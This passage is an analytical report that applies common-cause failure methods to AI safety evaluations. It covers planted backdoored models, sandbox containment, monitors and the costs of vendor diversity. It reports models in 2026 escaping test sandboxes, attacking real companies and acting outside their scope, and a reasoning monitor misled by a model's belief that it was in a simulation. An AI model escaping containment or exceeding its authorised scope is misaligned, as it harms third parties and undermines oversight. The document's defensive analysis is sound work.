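Engineers who design industrial safety systems also have little failure data, because a new system has no history. The standard IEC 61508-6 gives them a scored checklist. Its items include whether cables for the two channels run separately, whether the channels use different technologies, whether the design is simple and well tried, whether written procedures guard against maintenance errors, and whether staff are trained in common-cause failures. Each measure earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β.

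For electronic logic units, the values run from 0.5% for the highest scores to 5% for the lowest. For sensors and for equipment such as valves, they run from 1% to 10%, a range that includes the β of about 5% implied by the nuclear prior.

The standard also gives credit for frequent automatic self-tests. A shared cause such as overheating may not disable both channels at once, so a self-test can detect that one has failed in time for operators to save the other. In AI testing, an automatic check of the network before every run could serve the same purpose.

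The table below adapts the idea to the two invented evaluators from the earlier fault-tree example. Each writes its own tasks and sandbox settings and uses a different grader, but both use Inspect, rent the same cloud region and test in the same week. The adaptation is illustrative, and no data support its points.

| Area | What earns points | Maximum | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Different clouds, sandboxes and credentials | 20 | 8 |
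| Diversity | Different harnesses, tasks, graders and dates | 35 | 20 |
| Complexity | Simple set-ups with a long record of use | 10 | 5 |
| Procedures | Outside checks of settings, review of failed runs | 20 | 8 |
| Training | Staff know how shared faults have caused misses | 15 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 46 |

The analyst still has to convert 46 points into a value of β, and the hardware standard's range is probably too low. Solving the beta-factor formula for the two AI judges in Yang's study, described earlier, gives a β of about 0.47, nearly five times the standard's highest value. An AI judge paired with a rule-based filter was close to independent of it. A scale for AI checks would therefore need to run from nearly zero to at least 0.5.

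Suppose the analyst assigns a β of 0.5 to scores below 40, 0.2 to scores from 40 to 59, 0.1 to scores from 60 to 79, and 0.03 to anything higher. Evaluators A and B score 46 as a pair, so their β is 0.2. If B moved to another harness and another cloud, their score might rise to 61, which would lower β to 0.1. If each evaluator has a 10% miss rate, the chance that both miss a danger would fall from 2.6% to 1.8%.

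These figures are much less precise than they look. With slightly different weights, the move might not cross the 60-point boundary, and β would appear unchanged. Adding up points also lets a strength in one area offset a fatal weakness in another. For example, two evaluators could earn full marks for training and separate clouds while using the same faulty grader for every task.

A checklist is more useful for comparing two arrangements than for estimating the common-cause fraction itself. It can also prompt people to ask basic questions, such as whether anyone has shown that a test machine can't reach the internet.

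### Planting hazards and comparing the misses

An experiment can measure shared misses directly. Researchers plant hazards in some of a set of models, give the set to two evaluators, and compare which hazards each one misses. For example, a model might be trained to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, or to reveal its hacking ability only after receiving a password. The evaluators must not know which models contain hazards, and the set should include harmless models so that an evaluator can't succeed by flagging every model.

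Suppose there are 300 planted hazards, and each evaluator misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is

300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3.

If β is 0.3, the formula for two stacked checks gives

300 × (0.07² + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 10.

Chance alone will sometimes produce more than three joint misses. If researchers reject independence only when they see at least seven, they will reject it about 3% of the time when it is true. The table shows how often they would reject it at other values of β.

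| True β | Expected joint misses | Chance of at least seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 90% |

An experiment of this size would probably detect a β of 0.3 but would usually miss a β of 0.1, which is still enough to greatly weaken a set of three checks.

If the researchers observed ten joint misses, the best estimate of β would be about 0.28, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.59. That interval is still wide, but it excludes zero and, unlike the estimate from the 2026 incidents, it concerns misses. Evaluators that miss fewer hazards require larger experiments. If each missed only 2% of hazards, a β of 0.3 would produce about two joint misses in 300, too few to learn much from.

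The researchers can also investigate why the misses coincide. Suppose each evaluator tests every model twice, once in Inspect and once in a different harness. If joint misses are common when both evaluators use Inspect but rare when they use different harnesses, the harness is probably the coupling factor. If joint misses are about as common in both cases, the cause may be the tasks, the graders, or hazards that are hard for everyone to detect. Whatever the cause, a lab needs the joint miss rate to decide how far to trust two passing results. It also needs to know the cause before it pays for a change.

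Preparing 300 different models would be expensive. Researchers could train models to have ten kinds of hidden behaviour, with 30 variants of each, but variants of one kind might succeed or fail together, so the experiment could provide little more information than ten hazards would. It would be much cheaper to test only the graders by giving several of them the same 300 transcripts, some containing known dangerous actions. This would measure shared grading errors but not misses caused by the harness stopping a run too early. As an example of what large-scale work with frontier models can cost, METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free API credits, by METR's estimate.

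The result also depends on which hazards the researchers plant. If most are easy, both evaluators will look good, and the researchers will learn little about difficult hazards from the few joint misses. If all are hard for automated tests, two automated evaluators will look more alike than they would in normal use. Real dangers may also be subtler than the planted ones. Researchers can reduce these problems by having several teams design hazards without seeing the evaluators' methods, and by reporting joint misses separately for each type of hazard.

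## Reducing shared failures while keeping shared providers

A lab can reduce the risk of shared failures without leaving its vendor. It can remove the root cause of a fault, weaken the coupling factor that carries the fault to several labs, or limit its spread (how many runs, labs and outside systems it harms). After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic and the evaluators mostly worked on the root cause and the spread.

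### Anthropic's requirements for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its large effort since April to secure its own systems had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it also follows.

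By default, a hacking test must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox connects only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it. This removes the root cause of the Irregular break-ins, because a model that can't reach the internet can't attack a real company whose name matches its target's. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

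Someone must then verify the configuration before every evaluation. The evaluator also has the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision. If it escapes, it must stop and report it. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox this way at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and a short test would probably miss a weakness that a model finds once in a thousand attempts.

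These checks also address the root cause, and they are likely to find problems. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own recent evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

The evaluator must also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way. This check limits the spread by making a model less likely to exploit an open connection. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook had already listed unsolvable tasks as a common problem because they can make scores inaccurate. That summer, they turned out to threaten containment too. Making tasks solvable is not enough, however, as AISI found that its agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions to solve the task as intended.

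Every prompt must state the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions. For example, it should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make the second sentence false. Anthropic thinks a false statement of this kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

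Evaluators need to give agents more than a list of targets. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Clear instructions limit the spread only if the model follows them. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so evaluators can't count on newer models to behave better.

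Finally, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a human. Ending the run early limits how far the damage spreads.

Giving the monitor the scope of the exercise also addresses Irregular's complaint that everything in a hacking test looks like an attack. A simple rule can compare each destination with a list of permitted addresses, without judging whether the action looks hostile. A model's belief that it is in a simulation would not affect this check, although it misled the reasoning monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident. The rule works less well when a test allows wide internet access, because the list of permitted addresses becomes long or hard to define.

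Ending the run automatically is safer than waiting for someone to assess the alarm. Anthropic found in a separate review of its training environments that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

Several labs can meet all of these requirements and still share one vendor's test environment, so the coupling factor remains. The vendor could weaken the coupling by giving each lab its own copy, and by agreeing on and checking the settings with each lab separately. A mistake in one copy would then affect only that lab, although a mistake in the template for the copies would still affect every lab.

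### How the other organisations responded

| Anthropic's requirement | Link it cuts | AISI | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Root cause | Staff must justify access; finer network controls | Cut off in August until it has a new process | Reviewing how it assesses requests for access |
| Verification before each run | Root cause | – | Recheck each evaluation, including for name clashes | Reviewing what isolation it expects |
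| Solvable tasks | Spread | Extra checks that the intended route works | – | Already advised in May |
| Scope as an instruction | Spread | Limit in advance what a model could do outside its scope | Agree and document each set-up with the customer | Reviewing how it agrees scope |
| Real-time monitoring | Spread | New monitor that can flag or block actions | Better log tools and more manual review | Reviewing monitoring and stop conditions |

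A dash means only that the organisation's statements from the summer do not mention the measure.

AISI's changes are closest to Anthropic's, but AISI puts more weight on keeping some internet access. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. These controls could let an agent download a tool without letting it write to a stranger's software project. They are harder to get right than a complete block, because someone has to anticipate how an agent could misuse each permitted site.

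Irregular proposes the most work on communication, which makes sense if a misunderstanding left the connection open. It is also setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to check evaluations before every run, mainly for new name clashes, but Anthropic wants evaluators to verify the network too.

In August, OpenAI announced a review rather than a set of rules. The review would cover the subjects in the table, as well as how labs and evaluators handle credentials and report incidents. Google has published less. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes a Google vice president as saying only that the company had worked with its testing partner to adjust the testing procedures.

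### Checks that do not rely on the vendor's word

Anthropic's practices require someone to verify the sandbox but do not specify who. If the vendor does it and the lab accepts the vendor's report, the check adds very little protection. If Anthropic had asked Irregular to confirm that the test machines were sealed, Irregular would presumably have said yes, because it did not know about the open connection either.

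Suppose a vendor unknowingly leaves a connection open in one set-up out of 100. A signed statement from the vendor catches none of these cases, so the lab's risk of an undetected open connection stays at 1%. In the beta-factor model, all of the vendor's misses would count as shared failures. If the lab runs its own test instead of relying on the statement, and the test misses one open connection in ten, the risk falls to 0.1%.

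A lab can run such a test by starting a machine inside the vendor's environment and having it try to contact a server the lab controls. If the server records a request, the environment has a route out. This evidence comes from the lab's server, so it does not depend on the vendor's settings, logs or understanding of the set-up. The lab should try several kinds of connection, including any package registry or address service the environment uses, because a block on ordinary web traffic may leave these open.

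This test would probably have found Irregular's open connection, but it would not have revealed the unknown software vulnerability that OpenAI's models used to escape before attacking Hugging Face. It also would not have helped with AISI's incident, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. In early July, AISI described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, but such a search is not designed to flag access that staff granted deliberately.

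During a test, every request to the model passes through the lab's API, so the lab could run its own monitor there and not have to rely on the vendor's. However, some evaluators use settings that stop the lab from storing their tests, so that their secret tasks don't leak. A monitor that reads each request without storing it might satisfy both sides, if the evaluator trusts the lab to run it that way.

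Outsiders face the same problem. Woodward, the Surrey computer scientist, told The Record of Irregular's August post that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He said it gave no dates, no named owners for its corrective measures and no criteria for verifying them.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, made a similar complaint in a letter to Anthropic, asking whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. If nobody was, even complete logs could not have revealed the fault.

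### Staggered testing

Nuclear operators often test backup equipment one unit at a time, so that if they find a fault in one unit, they know to check the others. Labs that share a vendor could likewise stagger their tests and use the gaps to look for faults, which would make the same fault less likely to affect all of them at once.

Suppose that four labs use the same faulty environment one after another. After each lab's test, there is a probability d that someone finds and fixes the fault before the next lab starts. The expected number of exposed labs is then

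1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + (1 − d)³.

| Chance of finding the fault in each gap | Expected number of labs exposed | Chance that all four are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1% |

If all four labs test in the same week, they are all exposed to the fault, however good the reviews are. But the first row shows that leaving time between tests doesn't help unless someone uses that time to look for the fault.

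This is roughly what happened in 2026, when the incidents were already staggered by weeks or months. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first began in April, Google's were in May, and Meta's was in early July. If someone had found the open connection in April, a warning could have spared Google and Meta. Casar observes that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

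Finding a problem is also not enough if the people who find it don't pass it on. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, cited by Casar, an internal team noticed the models' unauthorised communication as early as late May but did not escalate it.

Labs have reasons to resist staggering, since the first lab in the queue takes the greatest risk and the last may have to delay a release. A vendor could avoid some of these problems by testing a less sensitive model first. Irregular normally runs an older model alongside the new one as a baseline, so it could run the baseline first and review the records from that run before starting on the new model.

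The review should look for unexpected network traffic as well as break-ins. At Irregular's upper limit of one incident in 10,000 simulations, a trial of 500 runs would have at most about a 5% chance of including a break-in. Any contact with an outside address is enough to show that the connection is open, and such contact is probably far more common than a break-in.

Staggering can also protect labs from errors in shared software. If one lab adopts a new version of Inspect two weeks before the others, it can rerun some old tests and look for unexplained changes in the scores. The other labs then avoid any fault that this comparison reveals. Staggering helps much less with an error that nobody notices, such as a grader's failure to detect a certain kind of dangerous answer, because the first lab has no reason to warn the others.

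### Warnings between competitors

A lab that finds a fault at a shared vendor can stop its own tests immediately, but its competitors stay exposed until someone tells them. In the summer of 2026, warnings between organisations took days, and one public disclosure took weeks.

| Who knew | Since | Whom they told | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 July | Irregular | 27 July | 4 days |
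| Irregular | 27 July | OpenAI | 29 July | 2 days |
| AISI | 28 July | OpenAI | 3 August | 6 days |
| Google | End of July | The public | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

The date for Google comes from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The first row starts on the day Anthropic found signs of internet access.

Anthropic's four-day delay mattered most for containment, because other labs' models could still have been running in the faulty environment during that time. AISI's delay was longer but less dangerous, since AISI had stopped the related tests within about an hour. Google's silence did not put the other labs at risk, because Irregular had already told them, but it left the public, and any lab judging how far one vendor's fault could spread, with incomplete information.

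Contracts between labs and evaluators are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know exactly what warnings they allow. Irregular's conduct gives some indication. It told OpenAI that the same environment had caused related incidents at other labs, so it evidently felt able to give a general warning. In public, it refused to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and it timed its post to follow its customers' statements.

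A useful warning needs much less confidential information than a public account. The vendor has to name the faulty component and version, give the dates, explain how to test for the fault and say whether it has fixed it. All of this concerns the vendor's own system. The warning can leave out which lab found the fault, which model was involved and how well the model scored. A contract could therefore give the vendor a day to warn every customer that uses the component, without naming the other customers.

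Model transcripts are more sensitive because they may reveal an unreleased model's abilities or the private data of a company it attacked. Irregular wants labs and evaluators to agree on a framework for sharing such evidence before an incident occurs. They would then not have to negotiate the terms while a fault is still active.

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator that works for several labs may be the first to notice a problem they share. Whether the public learns about it depends on the terms for publishing results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both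 companies had sought significant control over publication.

The labs worried that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people who said that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

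Anthropic replied that returning evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details. Evaluators can disclose that OpenAI made large cuts.

It is reasonable for labs to have some control over publication, since a report could reveal a technical secret or a way to bypass a safeguard. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge the risk. Publication also becomes less likely as more labs have to approve a report. If a report on a fault at four labs needs approval from all of them, and each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance of publication is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

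METR used a narrower arrangement for its report on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report and let the company decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but the companies had no editorial control. A lab could therefore keep evidence secret without changing METR's conclusions.

The labs and evaluators also discussed a rule against anyone working inside two labs at once. This would reduce the risk of leaks and the number of checks that depend on the same people, but it would leave fewer people able to see that two labs have the same fault. An evaluator with a separate team at each lab would need a permitted way for the teams to compare faults in tools and methods without exchanging the labs' secrets.

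### Supplier registers and oversight in banking

Banks also depend on a few outside suppliers, especially for cloud computing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for outside computing services. The register shows which services support critical functions and, for those, which subcontractors matter. Before signing such a contract, a firm must also consider whether it would become too dependent on one supplier.

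EU regulators use the registers to find suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. In November 2025 they designated 19 of these as critical, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. A lead overseer can inspect such a supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes. It can fine the supplier daily for withholding information, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier's service.

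The UK's critical third parties regime also regulates suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must test how well it copes with disruption and report serious incidents to the regulators and the financial firms affected. A similar rule would have required Irregular to warn each affected lab and a regulator, whatever its customers preferred to disclose.

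A register for AI testing could have shown a regulator, before the summer of 2026, that four leading labs used the same vendor for hacking tests. It would also have revealed any subcontractors that outsiders can't see. But a register lists contracts, not network settings, so finding the open connection would have taken an inspection or a technical test.

The main AI laws in force in late 2026 do not require a comparable register or put evaluators under direct oversight. California requires large developers to describe the extent to which they used outside evaluators and to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Neither law gives regulators a full list of the suppliers behind each safety test.

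*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two further steps. The EU's code of practice already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These measures could improve individual evaluations but may also send more labs to the same few evaluators.

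Large cloud providers can afford departments to answer regulators' questions, but the full financial rules would be a heavy burden for a company as small as Irregular. A lighter version could require labs to give a regulator a confidential list of their evaluators and main tools, and require evaluators to report shared faults. Only evaluators that serve several leading labs would face inspections.

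### When everyone follows the same rules

Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all want to develop common testing practices. But if every evaluator adopts the same rules, a mistake in those rules becomes another shared cause of failure. For example, a strict ban on internet access could make all evaluators underestimate how well models attack real networks. The labs' results would agree, and nobody would have a more realistic test to compare them with.

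A rule can also create a shared tool. OpenAI asks evaluators that measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding software. This guards against underestimating a model because of a weak private harness, but a fault in Codex could affect every evaluator's baseline. OpenAI calls the baseline a minimum, so evaluators can guard against such a fault by adding a harness of their own, if they have time.

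Evaluators can share a requirement without sharing the means of meeting it. For example, a rule might require proof before each run that the sandbox is sealed. One evaluator could use a network test, another could use a separate monitoring company, and a lab could use its own server. A bug in one method would then leave the others working. Using different methods doesn't help if the requirement itself is wrong, as it might be if the ban on internet access hid important abilities.

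A rule that creates some shared risk can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough ordinary failures. Suppose four labs use four separate evaluators, each with an independent 5% chance of a containment failure per year. A common set of rules lowers each evaluator's risk to 1%, but 0.8 percentage points of that come from the chance of a flaw in the rules that would affect all four.

| In one year | Separate rules | Common rules |
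|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| At least one lab fails | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| All four labs fail | 0.0006% | 0.8% |

The common rules prevent four-fifths of the failures but make it over a thousand times more likely that all four labs fail together. If each failure causes one unit of harm, the common rules are better unless a joint failure causes more than 20 units beyond the four from the individual failures. That threshold is the 0.16 failures avoided divided by the 0.8% chance of a joint failure. The comparison also makes separate rules look better than they are, because it assumes that evaluators who write their own rules would never make the same mistake.

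Common rules are most likely to fail everywhere at once when models become more capable than the rules were designed for. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as their abilities advanced. If AISI's old policy had been the industry standard, every evaluator's policy would have been out of date at the same time. To guard against this, common rules could expire with each new generation of models, so that evaluators have to retest the old assumptions before renewing the rules.

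## When a second provider is worth its cost

Better checks on a shared vendor remove some faults cheaply, but the lab still depends on that vendor's tasks, tools and judgement. A second provider reduces this dependence. It also charges a fee and becomes one more organisation with access to an unreleased model. Hiring it makes sense if

p × L × ΔJ > fee + added exposure.

Here p is the chance that the model has a dangerous property, L is the loss if the lab releases the model without knowing about the property, and ΔJ is the fall in the chance that every check misses it. The added exposure is the expected harm from letting another organisation use the model, for example through a leak or a containment failure.

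### A worked example

Every number in this example is illustrative. Suppose a lab runs two checks through one provider, and each misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. Their beta factor is 0.5, so the formula for stacked checks puts the chance of a joint miss at 0.0525. Moving one check to a second provider lowers β to 0.1 and the chance of a joint miss to 0.0181. With a 2% chance of danger and a loss of $10 billion, the move is worth

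0.02 × $10 billion × (0.0525 − 0.0181) ≈ $6.9 million.

This is the value of separating two checks that the lab already has. A lab with only one check would gain more by adding a second, about $9.5 million with the same provider or $16.4 million with a different one. A third provider would then add only about $1.5 million, even if β stayed at 0.1, because more than half of the remaining risk comes from shared misses.

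Now suppose the second provider charges $2 million and adds a 1% chance that the model leaks. If a leak does as much harm as a miss, but only when the model is dangerous, the added expected harm is 0.02 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $2 million. The lab comes out $2.9 million ahead. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Net value if less favourable | Net value if more favourable |
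|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | 2% | −$0.8 million (at 0.5%) | $22.4 million (at 10%) |
| Loss | $10 billion | −$1.5 million (at $1 billion) | $46.8 million (at $100 billion) |
| Each check's miss rate | 10% | −$0.3 million (at 5%) | $7.5 million (at 20%) |
| β with the second provider | 0.1 | −$2.2 million (at 0.4) | $4.5 million (at 0) |
| Added chance of a leak | 1% | −$1.1 million (at 3%) | $4.7 million (at 0.1%) |
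| Fee | $2 million | −$0.1 million (at $5 million) | $3.9 million (at $1 million) |

Changing any of the six inputs can reverse the decision. The chance of danger and the size of the loss affect the result most, and a lab could easily be wrong about either by a factor of ten. With the other inputs fixed, the second provider is worth its cost once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.8%.

But these two inputs multiply the harm from a leak as well as the benefit of a better check. When the expected loss is very large, the fee hardly matters, and a second provider is worth hiring if it lowers the chance of a joint miss by more than it raises the chance of a leak. In the example, the chance of a joint miss falls by 3.4 percentage points and the chance of a leak rises by one, so the second provider is worth hiring. If it lowered β only to 0.4, the chance of a joint miss would fall by 0.9 points,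 which is less than the rise in the chance of a leak. Hiring it would then be a mistake however dangerous the model was, even if the provider charged nothing.

Whether a second provider is worth its cost also depends on whose losses count. If the lab would bear only a tenth of the $10 billion loss, hiring the provider leaves it $1.5 million worse off, although society as a whole gains $2.9 million. A lab that follows its own interest would therefore decline, which is an argument for public funding or a legal requirement.

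The example assumes that the lab acts on every warning. If it acted on only half, the benefit would be $3.4 million, less than the $4 million cost. Little forces a lab to act. The Belfer Center found that of 211 adverse findings by outside evaluators, 40 drew policy responses, and only one of those involved binding action.

### Fees, access and scarce expertise

A fee of $2 million is plausible for a difficult hacking test. Axios reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said doing this responsibly would mean buying the vulnerabilities on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million, not including the cost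 of running the test.

One frontier lab told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would mean deliberately running a hacking test against real systems.

A second provider also needs access to the model, and outside testers already share a limited allowance of requests and work in short testing windows. If the lab doesn't raise the allowance, each provider can run fewer tests and may miss more. If dividing the access raises each check's miss rate from 10% to 15%, the value of separating the checks falls from $6.9 million to $3.9 million. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the chance of a joint miss returns to 0.052, and the lab gains nothing from the second provider.

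For some tests, there may be no second provider to hire. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI trained the model further to make it as dangerous as possible. It thought few organisations outside the major labs had the equipment and skills to repeat this, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the final procedure in response to their comments. A review like this costs much less than a second set of tests and can catch bad reasoning, but the reviewers still depend on the data the lab gives them.

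Two sets of results also take time to reconcile. If one provider reports a danger and the other doesn't, the lab has to find out whether the difference comes from the harness, the grader, the tasks or the version of the model, perhaps in the last week before a release. Common reporting formats would help. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government evaluators from ten jurisdictions, including the UK, the US and the EU, discussed this in late 2025 and agreed that others should be able to replicate an evaluation from its report. They didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be.

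Each new provider also adds a place where a model can escape. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to respond to containment failures with different causes at two unrelated evaluators, Irregular and AISI. Using a second evaluator had given Anthropic another source of evidence, but it had also given Claude another way to reach strangers' computers.

### The Mythos Preview access incident

In April 2026, outsiders gained access through an evaluator to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

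The group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group guessed the model's address from the naming patterns of earlier models, which it knew from the data breach at Mercor. Malicious versions of LiteLLM had caused that breach, so they also helped the group reach an unreleased model at Anthropic.

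The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks like building websites, and avoided hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. A week after the first report, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that three people were involved and that Anthropic had revoked their access.

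*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, as arguing that a leak was "bound to happen" and that each company Anthropic gave access to made one more likely. About 40 companies, and probably thousands of people within them, had access.

Lindner's argument is a weaker objection to a second evaluator than it might seem. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the model. With 40 partner companies and one evaluator, the chance of at least one leak is 18.6%, and a second evaluator raises it to 19.0%. A lab that has accepted the first risk can't easily justify refusing a second evaluator over another 0.4 percentage points. The lab would have a better case if the second evaluator needed a more dangerous version than the partners had, such as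 one without safeguards, or needed access months earlier.

### A new vendor, a new harness or a new method

The benefit of a second provider depends on what it does differently. In the worked example, half of each check's 10% miss rate came from shared causes. Suppose three of those five percentage points come from the harness, one from the vendor's staff and tasks, and one from the information the lab supplies. Suppose also that each check's total miss rate stays at 10%, because a new component brings its own faults.

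| Change to one of the two checks | β | Chance of a joint miss | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5.25% | – |
| New vendor, same harness | 0.4 | 4.36% | $1.8 million |
| Same vendor, second harness | 0.2 | 2.64% | $5.2 million |
| New vendor and new harness | 0.1 | 1.81% | $6.9 million |

The new vendor on the same harness is worth less than half of its $4 million cost, even though it looks like an independent outside check. Asking the existing vendor to use a second harness gives three-quarters of the full benefit without giving another organisation access to the model. These results depend on the assumption that the harness causes most of the shared misses. If the vendor's tasks caused three points and the harness one, the two middle rows would swap values. A lab should therefore draw the fault tree before it chooses a provider.

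Adding a second vendor protects against containment failures better than adding a second harness from the same vendor. A second harness at Irregular would have used the same open internet connection, whereas another vendor would probably have configured its own network.

Changing the method may help more than changing the vendor or the harness, because checks of the same kind tend to miss the same dangers. A lab could pair a hacking test with expert review of the transcripts, much as Yang paired an AI judge with a rule-based filter.

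The choice between a public and a private body mainly affects incentives. Private evaluators rely on the labs for access and often for income. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, although some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Even so, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side" because access is voluntary. A government institute doesn't need a lab's money, but it can also lose access, as AISI's absence from the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 showed.

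Engineers have not found a general rule for which differences are worth paying for. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the practices that software developers use to make redundant programs differ and concluded that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendation.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

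A lab can also get a second set of tests from a competitor. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some safeguards around their models for the exercise.

This arrangement avoided several of the drawbacks above. The tests and experts were already in place, and the models were already public, so neither lab had to give a competitor access to an unreleased one. It also brought in different methods. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of areas outside OpenAI's own priorities, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

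PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI wrote that the findings generally matched its existing research priorities. A lab can read this agreement as confirmation or as a sign that the two companies look for similar things.

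The results were hard to compare. One of OpenAI's tests reused attack prompts that people had developed against particular models, so other models could do well because the attacks weren't designed for them. In another, Claude seemed more vulnerable than o3 until OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes, after which the two were about equal. A lab that received only the first score from a competitor would have drawn the wrong conclusion. OpenAI suggested more standardized test software to make later exercises easier, but this would also give the two labs a new shared component.

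Because the models were already public, this exercise could not stop a dangerous release. Testing before release would bring back the risk of leaks, because each lab would have to show its newest model to a competitor, the party it would least want to learn about it. A competitor has a reason to look hard for faults, but two labs that test each other repeatedly might both learn to be lenient.

### One good version or several ordinary ones

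Software engineers have argued over a similar choice. In 1997, Les Hatton asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on one excellent program or on three ordinary ones whose outputs are put to a vote, and he favoured the three. He accepted that separately written programs fail together too often, but voting still reduced failures by more than he thought developers could achieve by perfecting a single program. He also expected the advantage to grow as programs improved.

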